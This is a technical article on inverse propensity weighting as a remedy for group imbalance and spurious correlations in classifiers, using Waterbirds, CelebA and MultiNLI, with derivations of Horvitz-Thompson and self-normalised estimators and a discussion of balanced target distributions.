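# Inverse propensity weighting for group-imbalanced training and spurious correlations

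## Groups, spurious correlations and why average training fails

Inverse propensity weighting is a statistical correction for data that contain too many cases of some kinds and too few of others. In machine learning, it multiplies each training example's loss, which measures how wrong the model's prediction is on that example, by the inverse of how over-represented examples of its kind are. Rare kinds then count for more and common kinds for less. Statisticians developed the method for surveys. Classifiers often rely on features that accompany the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with it, and machine-learning researchers use the method mostly to counter this.

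*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists several such features. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most butterfly pictures also show flowers, and most pictures of the tench, a fish, show a fisherman holding it. Neural networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

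### Waterbirds and its four groups

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a small artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other birds). The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

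The label, *y*, is the answer the classifier should give, here the type of bird. The attribute, *a*, is a property of the input that correlates with the label in training but does not define it, here the background. A group, *g*, is all examples that share one combination of label and attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and Sagawa and colleagues made their sizes very unequal by placing 95% of the birds of each type on the matching background.

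| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 5,794 |

The counts are from *ExMap* (2024), and *SwordBench* (2026) gives the same ones. Kirichenko and colleagues mistakenly swap the two bird types when they list the four training counts, as do Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. According to the dataset's creators, the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.

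The link between background and bird in this training set is a spurious correlation, an association between attribute and label that holds in training but may not hold in deployment. It does not hold in the test set, where half the birds of each type stand on each background. Waterbirds is still in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses it to test a vision-language model prompted to ignore the background.

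### What an average hides

The risk of a model is its expected loss on examples drawn from some distribution. The group risk *R_g* is the same quantity for examples drawn from group *g* alone. If *p(g)* is the training share of the group, the fraction of the training distribution that belongs to it, then the risk on the training distribution is

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g p(g)\, R_g(\theta),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Nobody can compute an expected loss exactly, so the usual training procedure minimises the average over the *n* examples at hand:

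$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It makes no use of the attribute, and every image carries the same weight.

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Sagawa and colleagues measured both after ordinary ERM training on Waterbirds, a dataset of composite images, and on two larger datasets that are not composites.

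CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits. The classifier predicts whether a person has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. In the training set, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 pictures show blond men.

In MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". Of the training pairs with such a word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one.

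| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The CelebA model has excellent average accuracy but is right less than half the time on its worst group. On Waterbirds, the average hides the failure because it gives small groups little weight. The test set is balanced, so Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set to get their 97.3%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set. If they are the group with 60% accuracy, their errors lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

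These models were trained to convergence with standard settings and classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. Almost all the errors appear on new images, which causes considerable trouble when the loss is weighted.

In a fourth benchmark, CivilComments, the classifier labels comments from online forums as toxic or non-toxic. The attribute, in its simplest version, is whether the comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim. Of the comments that mention one, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. This correlation is much weaker than the one in Waterbirds, and the smallest group has 12,731 comments. Yet ERM reached only 61.3% worst-group accuracy in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, so the problem can occur even when no group is tiny.

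The ERM figures depend heavily on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, data held back for such choices. Tuned this way, plain ERM reached 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 79.7% on that of CelebA, far above the 60.0% and 41.1% in the table. This tuning requires attribute labels for the validation set. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points, averaged over the four datasets. Beating 60% on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence for a weighting method unless ERM has been tuned equally hard.

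### Why the average favours the shortcut

A classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. A classifier that ignores the background and judges the bird, with a 6% error rate in every group, has an average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy of 94%. Ranking the two by average error therefore favors the first.

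Early on, real training produces something close to the first classifier. After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group.

Most classifiers combine evidence from the bird and the background, and minimizing average error pushes them to rely on the background less obviously but just as strongly. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 3,498 show landbirds. To make the fewest errors on this distribution, a classifier that sees a land background should start with odds of about 62 to 1 in favor of a landbird and answer "waterbird" only if the bird's appearance outweighs those odds. A clear view of a pelican probably would, but a small dark duck, half turned away, might not. If the four groups were the same size, a land background would leave the odds at 1 to 1, and the classifier would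 have to rely on the bird.

Using the background therefore helps on the training distribution and becomes a problem only when the mix of groups changes. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in linear regression, a model's dependence on the spurious feature trades off against its test loss, so some dependence can improve performance on data like the training data.

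ERM can also learn a spurious feature that offers no advantage in average risk. Idrissi and colleagues showed this with a toy problem based on an earlier design. Its core feature separated the two classes almost perfectly, and a classifier that used it alone would err about once in a hundred billion cases. A spurious feature had a correlation of only 0.8 with the label, but its scale was four times larger, so the model learned it faster. Another 1,200 features were noise. The core feature alone would have brought the risk close to zero in every group, but the ERM model used the spurious feature for the majority of each class and the noise features to memorise the exceptions. How quickly a model can learn a feature therefore matters as well as how often the feature is right, and correcting the group shares addresses learning speed less directly.

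Still, the shares matter a great deal. Kirichenko and colleagues generated versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation between bird and background, trained the same kind of network on each with ERM, and tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
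|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The left-hand results fall steeply, while the right-hand ones hardly change. Even the network trained without any mismatched images could recognise the birds once the background was removed. All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which surely helped, though the paper reports similar findings on other datasets without pretraining. The networks went wrong by giving the background too much weight in the final prediction. This is encouraging for any remedy that changes how much each group contributes to training, because the network does not have to learn to recognise birds from 56 pictures.

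Kirichenko and colleagues could balance the groups by pasting more birds onto more backgrounds. A hospital with a fixed archive of X-rays can't create new examples this way, but it can discard examples from the large groups, or keep everything and give the rare examples more weight.

### Where the weights come from

The second option comes from survey sampling. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) deals with surveys in which some members of a population are more likely to be sampled than others. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator weights each sampled unit by the inverse of its probability of selection, so a household with a 1-in-50 chance of being selected counts as fifty households.

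The word "propensity" comes from medical and social statistics. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) defined the propensity score as the probability that a person receives a treatment, given what the researcher has observed about that person. They used the score to match patients, subdivide them and adjust comparisons between them, but did not weight by its inverse. They also required the probability to lie strictly between zero and one. The corresponding condition for group-imbalanced training, also called positivity, is that every group in the target distribution occurs in the training data.

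The usual starting point for weighting in learning algorithms is Shimodaira (2000). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes how Shimodaira treated the case in which the distribution of inputs changes between training and testing but the relation of label to input stays fixed. Shimodaira multiplied each training loss by an importance weight, which is the input's probability density under the test distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. Zadrozny (2004) wrote the weight in terms of the probability that an example is selected for the training set, which is almost the same formula that survey statisticians use.

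For group-imbalanced data, the propensity is the probability that an example from a given group enters the training set, or any quantity proportional to it. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use the simplest version and divide each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so all groups contribute equally. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

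It is far from clear that 56 photographs are enough for this. Before trusting the result, a survey statistician would ask under what assumptions the weighted loss estimates the risk that matters in deployment. They would also ask which of the many reweighting schemes in machine learning, some of which are not described in terms of propensities, are instances of this estimator. Finally, they would ask how the estimator fails when the groups are guessed, when a group is tiny or missing, or when the network can fit every training example regardless of its weight.

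## How inverse propensity weights give an unbiased estimate of risk

Dividing each loss by its group's share of the training set gives an unbiased estimate of the risk in deployment if three assumptions hold: group-conditional stability, positivity and correct propensities. "Unbiased" means that the estimates would average out to the true risk over repeated draws of the training set.

### Weighting as a change of distribution

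Let *q(g)* be the target share of group *g*, its fraction of the distribution on which the model should do well. The examples below use a uniform target, which gives each of the four Waterbirds groups a share of one quarter, though other targets are possible. The target risk is

$$R_q(\theta) = \sum_g q(g)\, R_g(\theta).$$

The formula uses *R_g*, the expected loss on examples of group *g* from the training distribution, as the group's expected loss in deployment. This is valid if the distribution of examples within each group is the same in training and deployment, an assumption called group-conditional stability. For example, waterbirds on land would have the same mix of species, poses and forests in both. For a single model, it would be enough for the average loss in each group to stay the same, but the full assumption guarantees this for every model.

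Now multiply each training loss by the ratio of target share to training share:

$$\hat{R}_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(g_i)\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad w(g) = \frac{q(g)}{p(g)}.$$

For a fixed model θ, the expectation of this weighted loss is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}_w(\theta)\big] &= \mathbb{E}\big[w(g)\,\ell(\theta; x, y)\big] \\
&= \sum_g p(g)\, w(g)\, R_g(\theta) \\
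&= \sum_g p(g)\, \frac{q(g)}{p(g)}\, R_g(\theta) \\
&= \sum_g q(g)\, R_g(\theta) = R_q(\theta).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because all *n* examples come from the same distribution, so their average has the same expectation as any one of them. The second line splits that expectation by group and factors out the weight, which is constant within a group, leaving the group risk. The third line substitutes the formula for the weight, which requires positivity, meaning that *p(g)* is nonzero for every group in the target. The last line cancels the two training shares, which requires correct propensities, because the *p(g)* in the weight's denominator must equal the group's true share in training.

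Kimura and Hino work through the same cancellation for Shimodaira's density ratio. That ratio is very hard to estimate for photographs, and they note that the estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart. With groups, images within each group are distributed the same way in both, so that part of the ratio cancels. This leaves four numbers, which anyone with attribute labels can get by counting.

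### A worked estimate on Waterbirds

Suppose a classifier trained on other data has error rates of 1%, 20%, 40% and 5% on the four groups. These rates are invented, but their pattern is typical of a model that relies on the background. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the error rate. If the target distribution is uniform over the four groups, each group's weight is 0.25 divided by its share of the training data.

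| Group | Training images | Weight | Error rate | Points added to plain average | Points added to weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 1% | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.51 | 20% | 0.77 | 5.00 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.41 | 40% | 0.47 | 10.00 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 5% | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Total | 4,795 | | | 3.07 | 16.50 |

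The plain average error is about 3.1%. The weighted average is 16.5%, which equals the ordinary mean of the four error rates. The plain average estimates the error on new images distributed like the training set, while the weighted average estimates the error on a balanced set.

The weighted estimate depends heavily on very few pictures. Each mistake on a waterbird on land moves it by 0.45 percentage points, while each mistake on a landbird on land moves it by 0.007. Although the estimate is unbiased, it can still be inaccurate if the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land happen to be unrepresentative, so its variance needs separate treatment.

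### Weighting as a repair for missing data

Survey statisticians derive the same weights from a different starting point. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) traces the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz (1943), who suggested giving more weight to observed units of types that are less likely to be observed. Horvitz and Thompson then proved that their estimator is unbiased.

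To apply this to groups, imagine an ideal dataset of *N* examples drawn from the target distribution. Most of it is missing. Let *s_j* be 1 if example *j* made it into the training set and 0 if it did not, and let π(*g*), the propensity, be the probability that an example of group *g* made it. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the risk is

$$\hat{R}_{HT}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{s_j}{\pi(g_j)}\, \ell(\theta; x_j, y_j).$$

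Only observed examples contribute, because *s_j* is zero for the rest. Hold the ideal dataset fixed, write ℓ_j for the loss on example *j*, and average over which examples happen to survive:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_s\big[\hat{R}_{HT}(\theta)\big] &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_j]}{\pi(g_j)}\, \ell_j \\
&= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(g_j)}{\pi(g_j)}\, \ell_j \\
&= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j.
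\end{aligned}$$

The result is the unweighted average over the complete ideal dataset, and the expectation of that average is the target risk. As before, dividing by π(*g*) requires positivity, and the cancellation in the second line requires the true propensities.

Group-conditional stability now means that an example's chance of survival depends only on its group. This assumption would fail if blurred waterbirds on land went missing more often than sharp ones, and the surviving pictures would then be easier to classify than the missing ones they stand in for. Statisticians call the general version of the assumption "missing at random". *Information projection approach to propensity score estimation for handling selection bias* (2021) states it as the condition that the outcome is independent of whether it is observed, given the recorded covariates, and for group weights the only covariate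 is the group.

The two sets of weights differ only by a constant. Among the survivors, the share of group *g* is its target share times its propensity, divided by the overall survival rate:

$$p(g) = \frac{q(g)\,\pi(g)}{\bar{\pi}}, \quad \bar{\pi} = \sum_{g'} q(g')\,\pi(g'), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{\pi(g)} = \frac{1}{\bar{\pi}} \cdot \frac{q(g)}{p(g)}.$$

The smallest balanced dataset that Waterbirds could have been subsampled from has 3,498 images in each group, 13,992 in all. The propensities are then 1 for landbirds on land, 0.053 for landbirds on water, 0.016 for waterbirds on land and 0.302 for waterbirds on water. Their inverses are 1, 19.0, 62.5 and 3.3. Multiplying these by the overall fraction of images kept, 4,795/13,992 or 0.343, reproduces the weights in the table.

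This dataset is hypothetical, and its size is arbitrary. If it were twice as large, every propensity would halve and so would the survival rate, so the survival rate times each inverse propensity would stay the same. Any quantity proportional to the propensity can therefore be used in its place.

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) checked the estimator on data they knew in full. They filled in a table of ratings by 944 users for 1,683 films, then hid about 95% of it. High ratings were the most likely to stay visible, as on real film sites, where people mostly watch and rate what they expect to like. A four-star or five-star rating was 64 times as likely to stay visible as a one-star rating, which is close to the 62 to 1 imbalance in Waterbirds.

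They then scored several sets of predictions by their average error in stars. One set was perfect except that it gave five stars to some one-star films, and its true error was 0.102. Another made a much milder mistake, giving five stars to some four-star films, and its true error was 0.026. The plain average over visible ratings was 0.011 for the first set and 0.173 for the second, so it ranked the worse set as better. Over 50 random draws of the visible ratings, the inverse-propensity estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

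Schnabel and colleagues also point out that the proof uses only each entry's own probability of being observed, so the observations can depend on one another in any way without biasing the estimate. Such dependence does affect the estimate's variance.

### Propensity of selection and propensity of treatment

The same algebra applies to Rosenbaum and Rubin's propensity score, because a treatment study is also a missing-data problem. Each patient has one outcome with the drug and another without it, but the researcher sees only one. Weighting the treated patients by the inverse of their probability of treatment makes them represent all patients. Schnabel and colleagues apply this analogy to films, where showing a film to a user corresponds to giving a drug to a patient, and the rating is the outcome.

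A group's propensity, by contrast, concerns selection into the dataset, and it may depend on the label. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for positive-unlabelled learning, in which only some positive examples are labelled and all other examples are unlabelled. It defines propensity as the probability that a positive example is labelled, and calls this conditioning on the class a crucial difference from causal inference.

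The two uses become more similar if we regard the background as the treatment and the type of bird as the patient's characteristics. A landbird then has a 95% chance of "receiving" a land background and a 5% chance of a water background. Weighting by the inverse of these probabilities removes the association between bird and background. But waterbirds still make up 23% of the weighted data, so the target differs from the uniform one, and the example classifier's weighted error would be 13.3% instead of 16.5%. Because "inverse propensity weights" can refer to either weighting, it helps to check which probability was inverted.

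### What happens when an assumption fails

Let *p̂(g)* be the training share that someone puts into the weight, which may differ from the real one. The expectation of the weighted loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}_w(\theta)\big] = \sum_{g:\, p(g) > 0} q(g)\, \frac{p(g)}{\hat{p}(g)}\, R_g^{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

while the quantity of interest is the sum of *q(g)* times the deployment risk over all groups in the target.

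If positivity fails, the sum omits a group. Removing all 56 waterbirds on land from the example, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the estimate's expectation by 10 points to 6.5%, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Zhao allows the smallest sampling probability to shrink towards zero as the population grows, provided it shrinks slowly and always stays above zero.

When a propensity is wrong, the group's contribution is off by the factor *p(g)/p̂(g)*, which Schnabel and colleagues also derive for individual ratings. Underestimating a propensity therefore causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. Doubling the assumed share of waterbirds on land halves their weight and lowers the estimate from 16.5% to 11.5%, whereas halving the assumed share raises it to 26.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that underestimated propensities, especially those close to zero,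 can cause large bias. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that it may help to overestimate small propensities deliberately, if this reduces the estimate's variability more than it increases its bias.

Rough propensity estimates can still be much better than none. When Schnabel and colleagues made their propensity estimates progressively worse, the weighted estimates of prediction error were never less accurate than the plain average. The plain average also relies on an assumption about propensities, which is that they are all equal.

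A failure of group-conditional stability is the hardest to handle, because recomputing the four weights can't correct for a change within a group. If the classifier gets 60% of waterbirds on land wrong in deployment instead of 40%, its true target risk is 21.5%, but the estimate stays at 16.5%.

### Counted shares and normalised weights

The derivations treat the training shares as known, but in practice people count them and use *n_g/n*, where *n_g* is the number of training examples in group *g*. This changes the estimator slightly. Substituting the counts gives

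$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(g_i)}{n_{g_i}/n}\, \ell_i = \sum_g q(g)\, \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell_i,$$

which is a weighted mean of the average losses in the groups. Each of those averages is unbiased for its group's risk whatever the counts turn out to be, so the whole is unbiased too, provided that no group is empty.

Estimated shares usually work better than known ones. Suppose the true share of waterbirds on land is 56 in 4,795, but a new sample of the same size contains 70 of them. If we use the true share, each still gets a weight of 21.41, and together they make up 31% of the balanced estimate instead of the intended 25%. Estimating the share from the sample lowers the weight, so the group makes up exactly 25%. Schnabel and colleagues found that estimated propensities sometimes gave more accurate results than the true ones in their film data. They attributed this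 partly to an effect like stratification, the survey practice of fixing each group's contribution in advance.

Another way to correct for such accidents is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*:

$$\tilde{R}_w(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w(g_i)\, \ell_i}{\sum_i w(g_i)}.$$

Survey statisticians call this the Hájek estimator, and machine learning researchers call it "self-normalised". Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, give an extreme example of why it helps. Ten units all have the value 1. One has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being observed, and the other nine each have a chance of one half. If four of those nine are observed, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the mean is 0.8. If the rare unit is also observed, the estimate jumps to about 10,000. The normalised estimate is 1 in both cases, because the rare unit's enormous weight is added to the denominator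 as well as the numerator.

Normalising the weights introduces a small bias, because the expectation of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the expectations. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. Improving on the Horvitz-Thompson estimator in this way always introduces some bias, since it is the only unbiased estimator that is linear in the observations, according to *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (2017). Wang and colleagues bound the change that normalisation makes by the relative gap between the sum of the weights and its expected value. If the weights add up to 5% more than expected, normalisation lowers an estimate of 16.5% to 15.7%.

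Lower variance is the usual result but not a certain one. For large samples, Khan and Ugander's formula makes the two variances proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\ell^2\right] \;\text{(Horvitz-Thompson)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,(\ell - R_q)^2\right] \;\text{(Hájek)}.$$

The factor in front is large for rarely observed examples. It multiplies the squared loss without normalising, and the squared distance from the average loss with it. Normalising therefore backfires only when rarely observed examples have unusually low losses, so that the average loss weighted by this factor is less than half the overall average. Spurious correlations produce the opposite pattern, with the highest losses in the rarest groups, so normalising should nearly always help here.

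For the example classifier and samples of 4,795 images, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 2.3 percentage points with known shares and unnormalised weights. It is 2.0 points with known shares and normalised weights, and 1.8 points with counted shares.

When group shares are counted from the training set, the weights add up to exactly *n* over the full set, so normalising them changes nothing. Normalising does matter in the small batches that networks train on. In a random batch of 128 Waterbirds images, the size that Sagawa and colleagues used, the expected number of waterbirds on land is 1.5, and about 22% of batches contain none. The weights add up to about 97 in a batch with none of these birds and about 159 in a batch with three. If the training code divides each batch's weights by their sum, it divides by more when the batch has more of the rare images, so those images have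 less influence than intended. Dividing by the batch size avoids this.

### An unbiased risk and a good minimiser

All of this holds for a model fixed in advance. Training picks the model that makes the weighted loss small on these particular examples, and for that model the estimate is too optimistic. If θ̂ is the model with the lowest weighted training loss, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\theta \hat{R}_w(\theta)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}_w(\theta)\big] = \min_\theta R_q(\theta) \;\le\; R_q(\hat{\theta}).$$

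The left inequality holds because the minimum loss on any dataset is no higher than the loss of any model chosen beforehand. The middle equality follows from unbiasedness. The last step holds because no model can have a lower target risk than the best one.

Weighted training error can be much lower than the weighted error on new images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a Waterbirds network to convergence with plain ERM, and it classified every training image correctly, so its weighted training error is zero whatever the weights. Its worst-group accuracy on new images was 60%, which means an error of at least 10% under a target that weights the four groups equally.

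Schnabel and colleagues bound the gap between estimated and true error when a model is chosen from finitely many candidates. Their bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with the sum of the squared inverse propensities. For the imagined Waterbirds dataset of 13,992 images, at 95% confidence, it allows the true error to exceed the estimate by up to 38 percentage points for a single model and 64 points for the best of a thousand. These worst-case figures are far too loose to be useful in practice, but they show that choosing among models makes the estimate less reliable and that small propensities magnify this effect.

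Held-out data solve most of the problem, because the weighted loss on validation images is an unbiased estimate of risk for a model trained without them. The estimate becomes somewhat optimistic again if the same images are also used to choose among 50 settings, as in the tuning by Idrissi and colleagues. A final estimate therefore needs a separate set that wasn't used for any choice.

The converse also holds: a biased estimate can have a perfectly good minimiser. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant ruins it as an estimate of risk and leaves the best model unchanged. As Schnabel and colleagues note, normalisation is harmless to the choice of model for this reason, since the sum of the weights is the same for every candidate. (In practice a constant factor still changes the effective step size in training and the balance between the loss and any penalty on large parameters.)

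A low average loss over balanced groups also doesn't guarantee a good result on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks by drawing from every group equally often, which gives the same expected loss as weighting each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data. For both this method and ERM, they tuned the penalty on large parameters and the stopping time.

| Dataset | ERM, worst-group accuracy | Equal group sampling, worst-group accuracy |
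|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% |

The gains on the two image datasets were large. But on MultiNLI the balanced loss did slightly worse than no correction, and average accuracy also fell, from 82.8% to 81.2%. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that training overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

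## Choosing the deployment distribution that the weights imitate

The worked estimate gave each of the four Waterbirds groups an equal share of the target distribution. That is the usual choice, but researchers also call other distributions "balanced", and each leads to different weights.

### Several meanings of "balanced"

The equal-groups target gives each of *G* groups a share of 1/*G*. The equal-attributes target keeps the training share of each label and makes all *K* attribute values equally common within it, as using the background as the treatment did. The independence target keeps the training shares of both labels and attributes but removes the link between them. On Waterbirds, this means 74% of the images of each bird type have a land background.

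| Target | Weight | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Example error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | $\frac{1}{G\,p(g)}$ | 0.34 | 6.51 | 21.41 | 1.13 | 16.5% |
| Equal attributes | $\frac{1}{K\,p(a \mid y)}$ | 0.53 | 10.01 | 9.94 | 0.53 | 13.3% |
| Independence | $\frac{p(y)\,p(a)}{p(y,a)}$ | 0.78 | 5.18 | 14.73 | 0.27 | 11.7% |

The last column is the weighted error of the example classifier from the worked estimate. Waterbirds on land make up 25% of the weighted data under equal groups, 12% under equal attributes and 17% under independence.

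The choice matters even more on CelebA. With the group counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), each blond man has a weight of 29.3 under equal groups, 8.7 under equal attributes and 7.3 under independence. Equal groups would also raise the share of blond people from 15% to 50%, which few real portrait collections would match.

The Waterbirds test set follows the equal-attributes target. Sagawa and colleagues built it that way because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small for accurate estimates of performance. A plain average over the test images therefore estimates the risk under equal attributes, even for a model trained with weights chosen for equal groups.

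Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, divide each loss by *p(y|a)*, the share of the example's label among training examples with the same attribute. They relate this to inverse propensity weighting in causal inference. The expected loss becomes

$$\sum_{y,a} p(y,a)\,\frac{R_{y,a}(\theta)}{p(y \mid a)} = \sum_a p(a) \sum_y R_{y,a}(\theta),$$

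where *R* with subscripts *y* and *a* is the risk of the group with that label and attribute. Each attribute keeps its training share, and all labels count equally within it. On Waterbirds, after halving the weights so that they average one, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 31.7. That group then makes up 37% of the weighted data, and the example classifier's error is 18.4%. If the labels are equally common in training, this target is the same as the independence target.

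Do and colleagues tested the weights on images of digits with coloured backgrounds. When only 0.5% of the training images broke the link between digit and colour, the weights raised test accuracy from 80.2% to 96.2%. On a version of CelebA with the same share of exceptions, weighting the loss raised accuracy from 77.4% to 86.5%, while sampling examples in proportion to the same weights reached only 78.5%, even though both methods target the same distribution.

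Label and attribute are independent in all four targets. The targets differ in whether they equalise or keep the label shares, and whether they equalise or keep the attribute shares.

The label shares determine the odds a classifier should start from before using the bird's appearance. These odds are even with equal labels and 3.3 to 1 in favor of a landbird with the training shares, on either background. If 23% of the birds in deployment are waterbirds, a classifier that starts from even odds will predict "waterbird" too often.

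The attribute shares matter less once a model ignores the attribute. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use the independence target and note that other attribute shares would work equally well as long as none is zero. This applies to the ideal model, but with a finite dataset the shares still affect how large the weights are.

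Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that equalising only the labels, or only the attributes, does not make the two independent. For example, suppose Waterbirds is weighted so that the two bird types are equally common, with no adjustment for backgrounds. On a land background, the odds that a bird is a landbird fall from 62:1 to about 19:1, so the background is still a strong shortcut. On a water background, the odds that a bird is a waterbird rise from 6:1 to 19:1, so that shortcut gets stronger.

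### When balancing removes the shortcut

Independence in the weighted data does not by itself make a model ignore the attribute. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give conditions under which the best model does ignore it. They describe the data with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph makes the following assumptions:

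- The label *y* and the attribute *a* are correlated because of something unobserved, such as where the photographer was, and neither causes the other.
- Both affect the input *x*.
- The label affects the input only through *x\**, the label's own signal. In Waterbirds, this is the appearance of the bird.
- Some function recovers *x\** exactly from *x*. Nobody needs to know the function in advance.

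They also assume positivity. Deployment may then follow any distribution of the form

$$p_t(x, x^*, a, y) = p(y)\; p_t(a \mid y)\; p(x^* \mid y)\; p(x \mid x^*, a).$$

Only the factor with the subscript *t* can change. Waterbirds may appear on land in 1% or 99% of their pictures, but they remain 23% of all birds and look the same on either background. The independence and equal-attributes targets belong to this family, but the equal-groups target generally does not, because it changes the label shares.

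Makar and colleagues call the independence target the unconfounded distribution. Their Proposition 1 states that the best predictor on this distribution depends only on *x\**, and that its risk is the same on every distribution in the family. It also has the lowest risk of all predictors whose risk is constant across the family.

The proof is short. In the unconfounded distribution, the background carries no information about the bird type. The rest of the image depends only on the background and on *x\**, so once *x\** is known, the rest adds nothing. The best prediction from the whole image is therefore the best prediction from *x\**, and a model can make it because *x\** is recoverable. Such a predictor *f* has the risk

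$$R_t(f) = \sum_y p(y) \int p(x^* \mid y)\; \ell\big(f(x^*), y\big)\, dx^*,$$

which contains no factor that changes across the family. No other predictor with constant risk can beat it anywhere, because that predictor would then also beat it on the unconfounded distribution, where it is the best.

Under the proposition, another model can do better on a particular distribution. For example, a model that uses the background can do better on the Waterbirds training distribution.

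Waterbirds fits the graph well because its creators pasted the same kinds of birds onto both backgrounds. Natural photographs may fit it less well. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of bears, whose fur colour depends on where they live, so fur colour is evidence about both the animal and its surroundings.

It also matters whether the label affects the input or the input affects the label. In Makar and colleagues' graph, the label affects the input, as a bird's species affects its picture. Schrouff and colleagues also studied a task where the input affects the label, which was to predict from the text of an Amazon review whether readers found it helpful. They added an artificial attribute by attaching one of two meaningless endings to common words. The table compares models they trained on class-balanced data with models they trained on data where the label and attribute are independent.

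| Training data | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy without the correlation | Worst-group accuracy without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Label and attribute independent | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |

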